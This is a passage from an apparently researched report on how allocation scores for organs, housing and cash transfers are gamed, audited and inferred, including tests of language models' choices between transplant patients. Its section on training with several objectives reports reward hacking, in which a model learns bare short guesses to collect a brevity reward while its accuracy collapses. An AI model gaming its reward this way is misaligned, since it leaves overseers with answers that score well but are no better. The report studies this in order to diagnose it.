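Stricter selection on the faulty score helps at first and then erases all of the gain. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the tail of the error distribution (how often very large errors occur) determines whether over-optimising is merely useless or harmful. Across all 10,000 applicants, the faulty score would still correlate well with need. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) treats such correlations as only a first check, even when they are recalculated among the top scorers, and recommends examining what happens to the goal itself.

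**Broken causal links.** Suppose a hospital finds that patients who attend exercise classes survive longer after a transplant, mainly because fitter patients can attend. Ranking patients by attendance would favour fitter ones. But if the hospital drives everyone to the classes, attendance rises and no longer indicates who is fit. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish selecting on a measure from intervening to change it, and only intervention breaks the link in this way. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes a similar risk for AI systems. Longer answers may be better on average because they contain more information, but rewarding length can produce longer answers that are no better.

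Noise and extremes are therefore the main risks for an allocation score that only ranks people, at least until someone starts changing the attributes. Choosing the weights is also a form of selection. An optimiser that uses a fast approximate formula tends to pick weights for which the formula overestimates performance, which is a good reason to run the chosen weights through the full simulator again.

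### Training AI on several objectives

Developers of language models often combine objectives much as a composite score does. The model writes several answers to a question, each answer receives a reward, and training makes the better-rewarded answers more likely. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on mathematics problems with a reward for correct answers, then added a reward for answers shorter than 200 tokens (words or fragments of words).

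| Reward | Problems solved within four attempts | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63.4% | 310 |
| Correctness and brevity, equal weights | 22.0% | 9 |
| Correctness 90%, brevity 10% | 21.3% | 9 |
| Brevity counts only if the answer is correct | 58.1% | 175 |

When brevity and correctness had equal weights, the model learned to write a bare guess, which always earned the brevity reward and occasionally earned the correctness reward. Short correct answers existed but were harder to find.

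Reducing the weight on brevity to 10% didn't help, because the training method compares answers to the same question and rescales the differences between their rewards. When every answer to a hard question is wrong, the rewards differ only by length, and rescaling cancels the effect of the small weight. Similarly, if the leading candidates in a match run tie on everything else, their order depends only on distance, however small its weight.

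The last row uses a gate, so a wrong answer earns nothing, a long correct answer earns half the reward and a short correct answer earns all of it. An allocation body could copy this by giving points for proximity only to patients whose expected benefit passes a threshold. It would first have to agree on which objective takes priority. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't handle several primary objectives.

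*Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Yuan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern with equal rewards for accuracy, format and length. Over five training steps, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 25.8% to 9.0%.

Both of these experiments used fixed rules as rewards. Yuan and colleagues also tried learned objectives, using a reward model that rated answers for helpfulness, correctness and coherence. With equal weights, the average rating rose from 57.9 to 78.9 out of 100, and all three ratings improved. The ratings were highly correlated, so training had little opportunity to raise one at the expense of another. However, the same reward model supplied both the rewards and the final ratings, so the results can't show whether the answers got better or the language model learned to produce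 what the reward model overrates.

Adding an objective can also reduce over-optimisation if it covers something the first one missed. In *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026), image generators trained using an automatic test for the requested objects often produced simplified pictures with no background. Adding a reward for human preference delayed and lessened this problem, but shortcuts could still dominate after long enough training.

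It may be better to predict each objective separately and then combine the predictions, as the lung score does with its two survival models. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) found that a reward model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness did not consistently match models trained on only one of them.

These failures are probably more extreme than anything a score could cause on a fixed waiting list, because a score can only change who is selected from the people already on the list. Training can make a language model produce a nine-token answer that it would almost never have written before.

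### A crude score or no score

A score with these faults may still be better than leaving the choice to individual judgement. Suppose the housing agency values tenancy and need equally. The top 10% selected by the ideal score would have two ratings that add up to 2.08 on average. The half-weight score reaches 1.89, or 91% of that, and the score that ignores need reaches 1.23, or 59%. In this example, using the wrong weight for a trait lowers the total much less than leaving the trait out.

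Caseworkers who chose by judgement would also fall short of the ideal, because their judgements contain noise. Under the same normality assumption, their judgements would need a correlation with the true total above 0.91 to beat the half-weight score, but only above 0.59 to beat the score that ignores need. The lower threshold seems more achievable for people who can see the danger an applicant is in.

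Decades ago, psychologists such as Paul Meehl and Robyn Dawes argued for simple formulas, citing evidence that the formulas usually predicted outcomes at least as well as experts did. But allocating a scarce good involves more than predicting outcomes.

The UK liver scheme is a closer comparison, because its benefit score replaced transplant centres' own choices. Deaths on the waiting list fell at first, though the new national list may explain part of the drop. The heart simulation also can't show whether a score does better than doctors' choices, because it compares the composite score only with fixed tiers.

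A stable score makes errors easier to find because the same inputs always give the same result, but it also repeats those errors. When caseworkers misjudge people in different ways, some of their mistakes cancel out, whereas a score that undervalues cancer patients does so every time it ranks patients for a liver.

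## How hospitals, agencies and applicants respond to a score

Once people know what earns points, they may change what they report, which treatments they choose, or whether they follow the ranking.

### Two tasks and one measure

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, model an employee with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. One of their examples is the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test results. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect whatever the tests didn't cover, such as curiosity and creative thinking.

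Suppose a housing agency employs a caseworker to find flats and to visit tenants so that they keep their flats. The agency counts the flats found but can't measure the visiting. The caseworker is willing to work 40 hours a week for a fixed salary and doesn't mind how the hours are divided, so when the agency asks for 20 hours of each task, the caseworker does them. The agency then adds a bonus for every flat found. An hour of searching now earns more than an hour of visits, so the caseworker spends all 40 hours searching. If tenants without visits soon lose their flats, fewer people stay housed even though the agency is paying more.

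Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that the best contract in such a case is a fixed salary, even if the agency can count flats without error. The proof assumes that both tasks draw on the same pool of effort, that the uncounted task is essential, and that people do some work without a bonus. When the tasks compete less directly, a small bonus can help. For a worker who doesn't mind risk, their formula amounts to:

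best bonus = value of one more unit of counted work − value of the uncounted work it displaces

If another flat is worth 10 to the agency and displaces two visits worth 4 each, the bonus should be 2. If it displaces three, its net value is negative, so the agency shouldn't offer a bonus.

Hospitals and procurement organisations have an incentive to neglect unmeasured work when their patients' priority or their own ratings depend on only part of what they do, just as employees do when their pay depends on only part of their job. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest restricting the activities that compete with the unmeasured work instead of rewarding that work, or giving the measured and unmeasured tasks to different people.

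### Treatment chosen to gain priority

A doctor with a patient on the heart waiting list wants to keep the patient well and to get them a heart, and the allocation rules can make these aims conflict. In 2018, the United States replaced its three tiers for adult heart patients with six. A patient's tier depends partly on the device that supports them. A balloon pump, which inflates and deflates inside the aorta, puts a patient in the second-highest tier, while a durable assist device, a pump implanted for longer use, puts them in the fourth.

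*Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives* (Anagnostides, Zilberstein and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from Huckaby and colleagues showing that the share of patients bridged to transplant with a balloon pump rose from 7.0% to 24.9% after the change. The pump can reduce blood supply to the abdominal organs, and patients who have it longer bleed more. Some patients may therefore be taking a medical risk to move up the list.

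The figures don't show how many of the pumps were unnecessary. The new tiers moved balloon-pump patients up the list, so a larger share of transplant recipients would have had a pump even if no doctor had changed a treatment. Anagnostides and colleagues also acknowledge that a doctor may use a device to correct a tier that understates a patient's danger. That may be good care for that patient, but it moves someone else down the list, perhaps a patient whose doctor chose treatment on medical grounds alone.

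Under a composite score, a small change in treatment no longer brings a large gain, but the incentive remains wherever the score counts something that doctors control. Waiting time also creates an incentive, because heart patients who have waited longer in a tier go first, which rewards hospitals for listing people early. Of the patients who died waiting in the most urgent tier between 2010 and 2024, 13.7% died within a week of joining the list, too soon to benefit from priority based on waiting time.

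Hospitals also respond to their own ratings. Twice a year, the Scientific Registry rates them on deaths on the waiting list, transplant rates and one-year survival of the transplanted organ. A hospital can improve the first figure by removing a dying patient from the list as too sick for surgery. About 20% of heart candidates left the list for reasons other than death or a transplant. Hospitals recorded more than a third of these removals as too sick and nearly another third as "Other". Many were probably justified, since surgery can kill a very ill patient, but the codes don't show which. The UK liver figures count deaths and removals for deterioration together, so removing a dying patient as too sick wouldn't improve them.

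Anagnostides and colleagues found a small but statistically significant rise in heart transplants and accepted offers in May, just after one of the two yearly reporting deadlines. Hospitals may be postponing risky operations until a new reporting period begins. This explanation is tentative because the researchers describe the pattern only for the spring deadline.

Patients can also respond to the rules by registering at more than one hospital, which is allowed. Only 2.16% of heart patients did so, but 80% of them received a transplant, compared with 73% of the others. Registering at several hospitals suits people who can afford repeated assessments and long journeys.

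### Falsified severity

In Germany, transplant doctors made liver patients appear sicker on paper than they were, which moved them up the waiting list. *Falsification-proof non-market allocation mechanisms* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2025) cites an estimate that organ donation fell by 20% to 40% after the scandal.

That fall in donation may have led to more deaths than the false reports did. Suppose falsification sends 50 of 1,000 livers to the wrong patients, who still benefit from them. If donation then falls by 20%, 200 fewer livers are available for anyone. The estimate of the fall has a wide range, and other causes may have contributed to it, but even a small loss of donors could outweigh the harm from the false reports.

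### Bypassing the list

A procurement organisation can also depart from the ranking. It may make an "open offer" to a hospital, which can then give the kidney to any of its patients. The hospitals it skips may never learn that a kidney was available. *Expedited Transplant Allocation Using a Paired Kidney Cohort* (Yu, Husain and colleagues, 2026) counted 4,595 out-of-sequence kidney transplants in 2024, or 22.6% of all deceased-donor kidney transplants. The table gives the median position on the match run at which procurement organisations first departed from the order.

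| Kidneys placed out of sequence | Number, 2020 | Number, 2024 | Position, 2020 | Position, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner kidney placed in order | 97 | 1,698 | 393 | 28 |
| Both kidneys out of sequence | 178 | 2,382 | 496 | 29 |
| Single kidney | 53 | 515 | 508 | 31 |
| All | 328 | 4,595 | 466 | 29 |

The fall in position may exaggerate how much sooner procurement organisations depart from the list, because each position is a patient and a hospital can refuse a kidney for many patients at once. In the first row, the median number of hospitals that had received an offer before the departure fell only from 14 to 10.

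*The impact of simultaneous batch turn downs and targeted kidney utilization decisions* reports two common explanations for the growth in departures from the list. Under a 2021 rule, kidneys were offered across wide circles around the donor hospital, so procurement organisations had to make more offers and deal with more hospitals. At about the same time, federal regulators revised the performance measures for these organisations, which now depend partly on how many organs are transplanted. The multitask model predicts more departures if regulators count transplants but not departures. According to Anagnostides and colleagues, the rate of departures fell from 20% in 2024 to 9% by early 2026, after federal scrutiny of them began in 2025. This fall is also consistent with the model.

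The case for rescue is that kidneys can spoil during a long search. Ashlagi and Roth (2026) point out in *Out of Sequence Offers* that procurement organisations offer many kidneys to hundreds or thousands of patients. Early refusals help identify the kidneys at risk. If one hospital refuses for several patients at once before surgeons have recovered the kidney, the chance that it goes unused rises from 28% to 35%. After five such refusals, the chance is 88%.

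Guan, Studnia and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Predictions for Assessing Hard-to-Place Deceased Donor Kidneys*, trained a model to predict from medical data and early refusals whether a donor's kidneys would go unused. The average predicted risk was 22% for donors whose kidneys all went to patients in order, 40% for donors with at least one kidney placed out of sequence, and 72% for donors whose kidneys all went unused. Kidneys placed out of sequence were therefore harder to place, on average, than those placed in order. The model may understate their risk, because it was trained on records in which some kidneys were used only because they were placed out of sequence.

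A study by Yu and colleagues gives reason to doubt that procurement organisations skip patients to avoid wasting kidneys. It compared 4,313 kidneys placed out of order with the other kidneys from the same donors, which had been placed in order. Those other kidneys were accepted at a median position of 9 on the list, so the donors' health can't have been much of an obstacle. An organisation worried about waste might be expected to offer the second kidney to the hospital that had just accepted the first, but only 15% of the second kidneys went there in 2024.

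| | Placed out of sequence | Partner, placed in order |
|---|---|---|
| Median hours in cold storage | 24.1 | 19.4 |
| Median distance (nautical miles) | 164 | 122 |
| Recipients not yet on dialysis | 17% | 10% |
| Median years on dialysis, for the others | 2.7 | 4.7 |
| Recipients with private insurance | 29% | 23% |
| Black recipients | 32% | 40% |

Bypassing favoured people who were better off and had waited less. It brought no measurable medical gain, since survival did not differ significantly between the two groups of recipients.

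The comparison is less fair to bypassing than it looks. The partner kidney was, by definition, accepted higher up the list, so the bypassed kidney would probably have spent longer in storage even if the procurement organisation had followed the order. One kidney of a pair can also be damaged or harder to transplant. Right kidneys, which have a shorter vein and are often harder to attach, made up 58% of the bypassed kidneys and 42% of their partners. The comparison also covers only 37% of the kidneys bypassed in 2024. Genuine rescues are more likely among the rest, where no kidney from the donor had been placed in order.

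If most bypassing saved kidneys, reducing it should increase waste. He, Thomas and Reed (2026), in *Impact of the 2024 Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network Kidney Donor Profile*, compared the year to October 2024 with the year after. The out-of-sequence share fell from 20.2% to 16.8%, yet the share of recovered kidneys that hospitals transplanted rose from about 70% to 72%. The comparison is confounded because the OPTN changed its measure of kidney quality at the start of the second year and procurement organisations recovered fewer kidneys. Among the lowest-quality kidneys, bypassing stayed at about 30%. Procurement organisations may have cut back where bypassing did little good and continued where it prevented waste.

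Even critics of current practice want some way to rescue kidneys. In *Is Expedited Kidney Donation More Effective Than In-Sequence?* (2026), an interview with two of the researchers behind the paired study, the surgeon Joel Adler says there is very little debate about that need. But it is hard to write a rule that people can't exploit. An OPTN committee drafted a fast route for kidneys at risk, which would have included any kidney that had been in cold storage for more than six hours when a hospital accepted it. HRSA (2025) objected in a July letter that the computer system overwrites the relevant times, so nobody could check them afterwards. A committee member had also asked what would stop hospitals from registering every patient for the fast route.

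Existing records can also misstate what happened. In a December letter, HRSA (2025) describes hospitals that accepted an organ for one patient and then gave it to another. The procurement organisation typically changed the first patient's "yes" to "no", so the final record shows a refusal that never happened. Counts of out-of-sequence transplants are therefore probably too low.

Ashlagi and Roth propose replacing open offers with a list that changes by published rules as refusals and test results arrive. A procurement organisation could also offer a kidney to several hospitals at once and give it to the highest-ranked patient whose hospital accepts. Surgeons would then spend time assessing kidneys that go to other hospitals. If the list changes after refusals, a hospital might refuse a kidney early in the hope that it returns for a patient the hospital prefers.

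### Checking a few reports

Estornell, Das and Vorobeychik, in *Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification*, model an agency that relies on applicants' own reports and can check only some of them before it hands out the resource. If a check exposes a lie, the applicant loses the resource and pays a penalty c, measured in multiples of the resource's value. For a lie that would otherwise succeed, with a probability p of a check:

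expected gain from lying = (1 − p) − cp = 1 − (1 + c)p

Applicants gain nothing by lying once the share of reports checked, p, reaches 1/(1 + c), where c is the penalty beyond losing the resource, as a multiple of the resource's value. If that penalty is four times the resource's value, checking one report in five is enough. If liars lose only the resource, the agency has to check everyone. Without any checks, it can remove the incentive to lie only by ignoring what applicants report about themselves, which may include the facts that matter most.

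When everyone above a threshold gets the resource, the best plan is to check at random among all the successful applicants who could have gained by lying. Checking some of them more often would make lying more attractive to the rest. Scarcity complicates this because the value of a lie then depends on what everyone else reports, and exposing one liar passes the resource to the next person. Estornell and colleagues prove that finding the best plan is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time.

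An agency can sometimes remove all incentive to lie without using the best plan. With k places, random checks among the k winners are enough if (1 + c) × checks/k is at least 1, where c is the penalty for a detected lie. For 50 flats and a penalty of four, that means ten checks.

The model fits organ allocation less well because a match takes only hours, so many checks would have to come after the transplant. The organ can't be taken back at that point, so the liar keeps the gain, and p has to reach 1/c, which means checking one report in four instead of one in five. The penalty also has to fall on the hospital, because the doctor makes the report but the patient receives the organ.

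Checks work best on false statements, such as a made-up laboratory result. They work less well on a balloon pump chosen to gain priority, because the pump really is inside the patient. Anagnostides and colleagues propose random audits in which a board decides whether the device was clinically justified, so the outcome would again depend on medical judgement. They also propose basing urgency more on facts that hospitals can't easily change, but the score would then lose any information the device gives about how ill the patient is.

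Audits can also find entries that keep patients from getting any offers. HRSA (2025) reports that one audit found four heart patients whose records accepted only donors aged 98 or 99.

### Rules that leave no reason to fake

Perez-Richet and Skreta design rules under which faking a score never pays, even without checks. Their condition is:

chance of the good at the faked score − chance at the true score ≤ cost of faking the difference

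Suppose an agency wants to house people with a need score of 50 or more, and each faked point costs an applicant 5% of what a flat is worth to them. Under a sharp cut-off, someone at 49 can go from no chance of a flat to certainty by faking one point. To remove the incentive to fake, the agency can let the chance rise by at most five percentage points for each point of need, for example from zero at 40 to certainty at 60. An applicant at 45 then has a 25% chance of a flat despite being below the intended cut-off, and an applicant at 55 has a 25% chance of missing out.

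Deterring faking means accepting those errors, and they grow as faking gets easier. If the burden of faking one point is only 1% of the value of being selected, the chance of selection can rise by at most 1 percentage point per point of score. It then takes 100 points to go from no chance to certainty, which makes the rule close to a plain lottery. The slope must also be gentle enough to deter the applicants who can fake most easily, so the same flat rule applies to those who would find faking hard.

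An agency that cared only about reaching the right people would do better to tolerate some faking, but applicants would bear the cost of it. Perez-Richet and Skreta prove that applicants, whatever their true score, prefer the rule that leaves no reason to fake, as long as supply is unlimited, which rules out organs and most housing. The cost of faking in their model includes expected penalties, so random checks can make a steeper rule possible. If checks raised the cost from 1% to 5% a point, the sloped part of the rule would shrink from 100 points wide to 20.

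### Ratings that can't hide a decline

Like any weighted sum, a hospital rating that averages several measures can rise while one of them falls. In *Score Design for Multi-Criteria Incentivization*, Kabra, Karzand and colleagues (2024) look for the smallest set of published scores that prevents this, so that if no score gets worse, no underlying measure does.

The number of scores an agency needs to publish depends on how the measures vary together. In one example, death rates from pneumonia and Covid-19 rise and fall together, so publishing either is enough. In another, hospitals can reduce pneumonia deaths only by using more unnecessary antibiotics, so the agency has to publish both the death rate and the rate of unnecessary antibiotic use. If all the measures can vary independently, it needs as many scores as there are measures.

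The method assumes that these relationships persist once hospitals start trying to improve their published figures. If a hospital learned to reduce only its recorded Covid-19 deaths, that figure would no longer be a guide to its pneumonia deaths, which could rise unnoticed.

Several scores also don't produce a single ranking when one hospital does better on some scores and worse on others. People comparing hospitals can work with that, but a match run needs a single order because somebody has to receive the first offer. Separate scores are more useful for rating the organisations that run the system. Regulators could publish each procurement organisation's transplants and departures from the list side by side. HRSA has taken a step in that direction with a public dashboard of possible out-of-sequence allocation by organisation, which it announced in *HHS Expands Oversight of Organ Transplant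 System with New Surveillance Tool*.

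## Inferring a system's trade-offs from its decisions

A table of weights shows how many points each attribute earns, but not how much a benefit to one person counts relative to the same benefit to another. An auditor can estimate that from the ranking and a measure of how much each person gains. Language models have no such table, so an auditor has to give them invented cases and see whom they pick.

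### The weight implied by a cut-off

Suppose two groups of housing applicants are at the cut-off for a supported flat, so the agency's rule gives them equal priority. A flat gives people in the first group 10 extra months of stable housing and people in the second group 6. Equal priority means that 10 times the first group's welfare weight must equal 6 times the second group's. The rule therefore counts a month gained by the first group as 0.6 of a month gained by the second.

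Most pairs of applicants give only a limit on the system's trade-off. If someone who would gain 6 months ranks above someone who would gain 10, each of the first person's months must count at least 1.67 times as much as each of the second person's. Comparing many pairs narrows the range of possible trade-offs.

The weights an auditor infers from a ranking depend on how the auditor measures each patient's gain. The UK liver score ranks Lund, who is 64, ahead of Frost, who is 28. Lund gains more within the score's five-year limit, so the ranking is consistent with equal weights. Over a lifetime, however, Frost gains 32 years and Lund gains 12, so the ranking implies that a year of Lund's life counts more than 2.6 times as much as a year of Frost's.

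The order in which a rule ranks households doesn't by itself show whose gains it weights most. A rule that puts poor households first may give their gains more weight, or it may weight everyone's gains equally and put the poor first because they gain more. It may even give more weight to the gains of the rich, if the poor gain so much more that they still come first. *What Do Policies Value?* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) develops a method for telling these cases apart and applies it to PROGRESA, a Mexican programme that began paying cash to poor households in 1997.

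### Fitting weights to a whole ranking

PROGRESA ranked households by a poverty score. The government also introduced the programme to villages in random order, starting with 320 in 1998 and leaving another 186 until 2000, so researchers could measure its effects.

1. Estimate each household's gain. The researchers compared households in the early and late villages at the end of 1999 and let the programme's effect vary with household traits. This gave every household a predicted change in consumption per person, in young children's sick days and in missed school days.
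2. Write down the value of enrolling a household: welfare weight × (β₁ × change in consumption + β₂ × change in sick days + β₃ × change in missed school days + 1). The βs are outcome weights. The 1 stands for the value of enrolling a household whatever the measured effects, and it sets the scale for the βs. The welfare weight depends on the household's income, size and indigenous status, and on the age and education of its head.
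3. Turn the ranking into inequalities. If one household ranks above another, its value plus a random error must be larger than the other's value plus a random error. The errors allow for mistakes in the ranking.
4. Find the weights that make the actual ranking most likely, using a ranked logit. In this model, the chance that a household with value V comes next is e^V divided by the sum of e^V over all the households not yet placed. Multiplying these chances together gives the probability of the whole order.
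5. Repeat everything many times, each time counting some households more and others less at random. This procedure, a Bayesian bootstrap, gives intervals that reflect uncertainty about the gains as well as about the weights.

As an example of the fourth step, suppose one set of weights gives three households values of 2, 1 and 0. The first household has a 67% chance of being ranked first, and the second then has a 73% chance of being ranked above the third, so the probability of this order is 49%. Weights that made all three values equal would give it a probability of 17%. If the agency used this order, the first set of weights fits its decision better.

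### What PROGRESA's ranking implied

PROGRESA ranked indigenous households well above otherwise similar ones, with a coefficient of 0.61 in a ranking model that leaves out how much households gain from the programme. But the programme also raised consumption more in indigenous households. When the model includes these gains, the coefficient falls to −0.17, which means indigenous households have a welfare weight about 16% lower than that of other households.

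The table converts the published coefficients into percentages. It also covers a revised score that the government adopted in 2003 and the researchers' 2023 survey of 429 Mexican residents.

| Change in welfare weight if the household | 1999 score | 2003 score | Residents, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| is indigenous | −16% | +6% | +7% |
| has twice the income | −12% | −5% | −5% |
| has one more member | +11% | +9% | +2% |
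| has a head ten years older | −15% | −1% | +4% |
| has a head who completed middle school | −52% | −34% | −6% |

If the 1999 score had kept the same outcome weights but valued all households equally, the ranking coefficient for indigenous households would have been 1.99 instead of 0.61. The programme gave these households priority, but less than their larger gains would have justified if all households had been valued equally. VoxDev's *The hidden values in government policy decisions* (2026), a summary by the same researchers, notes that critics who accused the programme of ethnic favouritism would have missed this.

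The evidence that indigenous households had a lower weight is less secure than the evidence that they didn't have a much higher one. The 95% interval runs from −20% to −4%, but the estimate becomes positive under some other reasonable assumptions. This happens if the researchers use only whether each household was eligible, or if they measure consumption in pesos instead of logarithms, which count proportional changes. The abstract of an earlier version concluded that indigenous households had a lower weight, while the published abstract says only that they didn't have a higher one.

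The weights inferred from a system's decisions depend on the unit used to measure gains. Suppose two households tie at the cut-off, and the programme would raise one's consumption from 100 pesos to 130 and the other's from 200 to 240. In pesos, the poorer household gains less, so the tie implies that each unit of its gain counts 1.33 times as much as the richer household's. In log consumption, it gains more, 0.26 against 0.18, so each unit counts only 0.7 times as much. Choosing the unit is therefore a judgement about how much an extra peso matters to a poor family.

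Residents' preferences point in the same direction as the 1999 score's on income, household size and education, and Björkegren and colleagues describe the two as similar. But residents put much less weight on all three, and their weights on income and household size could be zero given the uncertainty. Their preferences on indigenous households differ from the 1999 score's and are close to the 2003 score's. The survey took place 24 years after the 1999 score, so it can't show what Mexicans wanted at the time.

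On average, 55% of the value of enrolling a household came from enrolment itself, 45% from higher consumption and less than 1% from health and schooling, although the programme's stated aims included children's health and education. Families choose how to spend the money, so a government that trusts their choices should value giving them a larger budget and have no further view on what they buy. An outcome weight therefore measures how far the value implied by the ranking exceeds the value parents place on that outcome. The tiny share for health and schooling doesn't mean that the programme ignored them, but the large weight on consumption is strong evidence that the ranking did not simply reflect families' preferences.

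### What the method needs

Repeating this audit elsewhere first requires estimates of how much different people gain. A randomised pilot is the best source, but transplant networks can't allocate livers at random. An auditor would have to use statistical predictions, and would mistake any errors in them for the system's values. The original UK liver models appear to have understated how much cancer patients gain from a transplant. An auditor who relied on those models would conclude that the score gave cancer patients equal weight and ranked them low because they gained little.

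The auditor must also decide which outcomes count and which traits may affect the welfare weights. Some traits must affect people's gains but not their weights, because otherwise weights alone could explain any ranking. For PROGRESA, the researchers assumed this of details of household composition, such as the number of women aged 20 to 34. If two households match on income, size and the other weighted traits but one has a larger predicted gain, their order shows whether gains matter. This inference fails if officials saw certain kinds of household as needier for reasons that the data don't record. An auditor who doubts the assumption can fix some of the values, for example by giving all households equal weight, and infer only the rest.

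Finally, gains must differ enough between people and between outcomes. If every household gained the same amount, nobody could separate the welfare weights from the outcome weights. If consumption always rose in the same households where children became healthier, nobody could tell which of the two outcomes carried weight in the ranking.

Even an audit that meets all three requirements shows only which values are consistent with a ranking, not what anyone intended. PROGRESA's staff classified households as poor or not poor by income per person, then used traits such as housing materials and occupation to predict that classification. The trial had not yet measured anyone's gains, so the staff could hardly have decided to discount indigenous families' gains by 16%.

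An audit can also misidentify a real bias. If officials favoured one ethnic group and the auditor left ethnicity out of the model, the bias could look like a preference for whatever income level is common in that group. Björkegren and colleagues therefore advise including traits people fear a policy may use, as well as those it should use.

### Putting pairs of cases to a language model

A caseworker could paste two households' records into a chatbot and ask which should get a flat. An auditor can ask a language model about thousands of invented pairs of households, whereas researchers studying PROGRESA had only a single ranking.

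In a paired-choice test, some pairs of patients differ in only one trait, which shows the direction of the preference. Others set one trait against another. The auditor then fits a logit model, in which each trait adds to or subtracts from the log-odds of choosing a patient. Suppose the system picks the younger of two otherwise identical patients 73% of the time when they are 20 years apart. The log-odds are ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1, so each year counts for about 0.05. If the system picks a patient with one extra dependant 62% of the time, the log-odds are about 0.5. One extra dependant therefore counts as much as being 0.5/0.05, or about ten, years younger.

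The same division can express a preference as an amount of money. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (Reusens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) uses it to estimate what language models acting as travel assistants would pay for features of a trip, and compares the results with estimates for people.

The auditor can check the rate of ten years per dependant by pairing a patient who has an extra dependant with one who is ten years younger. If the rate is right, the model should choose each patient about half the time.

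Many language models give the same answer every time they see a case, which makes the coefficients hard to estimate. If a model always chooses the younger patient, the log-odds are infinite, and the auditor learns only the direction of the preference. The auditor can keep adding dependants to the older patient until the answer changes, or read the model's internal scores for each possible answer, as *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) does for models whose internals are open. *Same Facts, Different Updates* (2026) asks the model how strongly it recommends each of two patients, then adds one new fact about each and asks again. This can reveal a change in the strength of the recommendations even when the preferred patient stays the same.

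Auditors can also estimate weights on principles instead of traits. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) infers from clinical decisions how much weight language models and doctors give to patient autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm and justice. The data ruled out equal weights for 10 of 12 models and for the doctors as a group. The other two models may have unequal weights that the test was too small to detect.

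### Who gets the kidney

In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) gave nine language models choices that earlier researchers had put to people. In the first test, two patients needed the same kidney and differed in age, daily drinks or number of dependants. Nine of the 14 pairs varied a single trait, and the other five set traits against each other. Each model answered all 14 pairs 60 times.

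Like most people, the models generally chose younger patients and lighter drinkers, but they differed from one another on dependants. Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured patients with fewer dependants, the opposite of what most people chose. GPT-4o and both DeepSeek models favoured patients with more dependants when nothing else differed, but departed from the human majority when age or drinking also differed. Testing only pairs that differed in one trait would not have revealed this departure.

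A second test compared eight kinds of patient in 28 pairs. Patients were 30 or 70 years old, had one drink a month or five a day, and had either skin cancer in remission or no other major health problems. The 289 human respondents usually put age before drinking, but might choose an older patient if the younger one drank heavily and had had cancer. Both DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, while Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 always chose the lighter drinker. No exchange rate can be estimated for these models, at least within the range tested, because they rank patients much as if by strict tiers.

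Like PROGRESA's ranking, a preference for younger patients is ambiguous. It may reflect the years of life they would gain rather than their youth itself. An auditor could separate these explanations by stating that both patients would gain the same number of years, such as ten. In a third set of cases that included expected years gained, the models gave expected years gained more weight than people did, while people cared more about time spent waiting.

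The models' answers also didn't reflect how much people disagreed. Across the 14 pairs, people chose against the majority 17% of the time, whereas the models departed from their own usual answer between 0.2% and 6% of the time. When Dickerson and colleagues offered a coin flip as a third option, people chose it fairly often in nearly every case. The models seldom did, and wording such as "Both patients deserve the kidney" made little difference. An agency that relied on one of these models would therefore get a firm answer even where the public is split.

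### Reordering and rewording

An inferred exchange rate means little if it changes when the auditor asks the same question differently. Dickerson and colleagues repeated the 14 pairs with the model given no memory of earlier questions, with the questions in a different order, and with the two patients swapped. The table gives the share of pairs in which the model chose a different patient.

| Model | No memory | Questions reordered | Patients swapped |
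|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 36% | 14% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 29% | 43% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 7% | 7% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Almost all the changes were in pairs of patients with different numbers of dependants. The models' preferences on age and drinking were much more stable, so an auditor should report stability separately for each trait.

With the eight kinds of patient, removing the memory of earlier questions disrupted the models' choices more. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku switched from putting drinking before age to the reverse. Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro chose whoever was labelled Patient A when deciding between a young heavy drinker and an old light drinker in the same health. An auditor who always listed the younger patient first would have concluded that these two models gave age more weight than drinking, or the opposite if the older patient always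 came first.

Showing every pair in both orders exposes this problem. The auditor can also include position in the logit model as if it were a trait. *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems for multi-criteria decision-making* (2026) does this for models choosing between emergency department plans, then tests the fitted weights on pairs not used for fitting. Only two of six combinations of model and assigned role showed evidence that the plans' outcomes helped predict the choice once position was known. In the other four, the inferred trade-offs may have been mostly noise.

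*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* reports a similar weakness with investments. The models made coherent choices about the economic content, but they gave identical portfolios different weights when the labels or positions changed, by enough to change how a model would divide the money.

Rewording is harder to test, because new words can change the question. In *The Authority Expectancy Effect in Multi-Party Conflict* (2026), four of six models switched from treating an ear complaint first to treating a hand injury first when the prompt described a disaster. That may be sensible, since a working hand can matter more in a disaster. A fair test makes only changes that shouldn't affect the decision, such as replacing "one alcoholic drink a day" with "seven a week".

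The disaster prompt also led Claude to refuse 39 times out of 200 and Qwen 30 times. An auditor who discarded the refusals would estimate the exchange rate only from the cases the models answered.

The same study reports that a model's choice between two patients can contradict its ranking of a larger group. Logit models of choice, including the ranked logit used for PROGRESA, assume that adding a third candidate doesn't change the relative odds of the first two. If that assumption fails for the audited model, weights estimated from its choices between pairs may not predict how it would rank a whole waiting list.

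### Ranking real households

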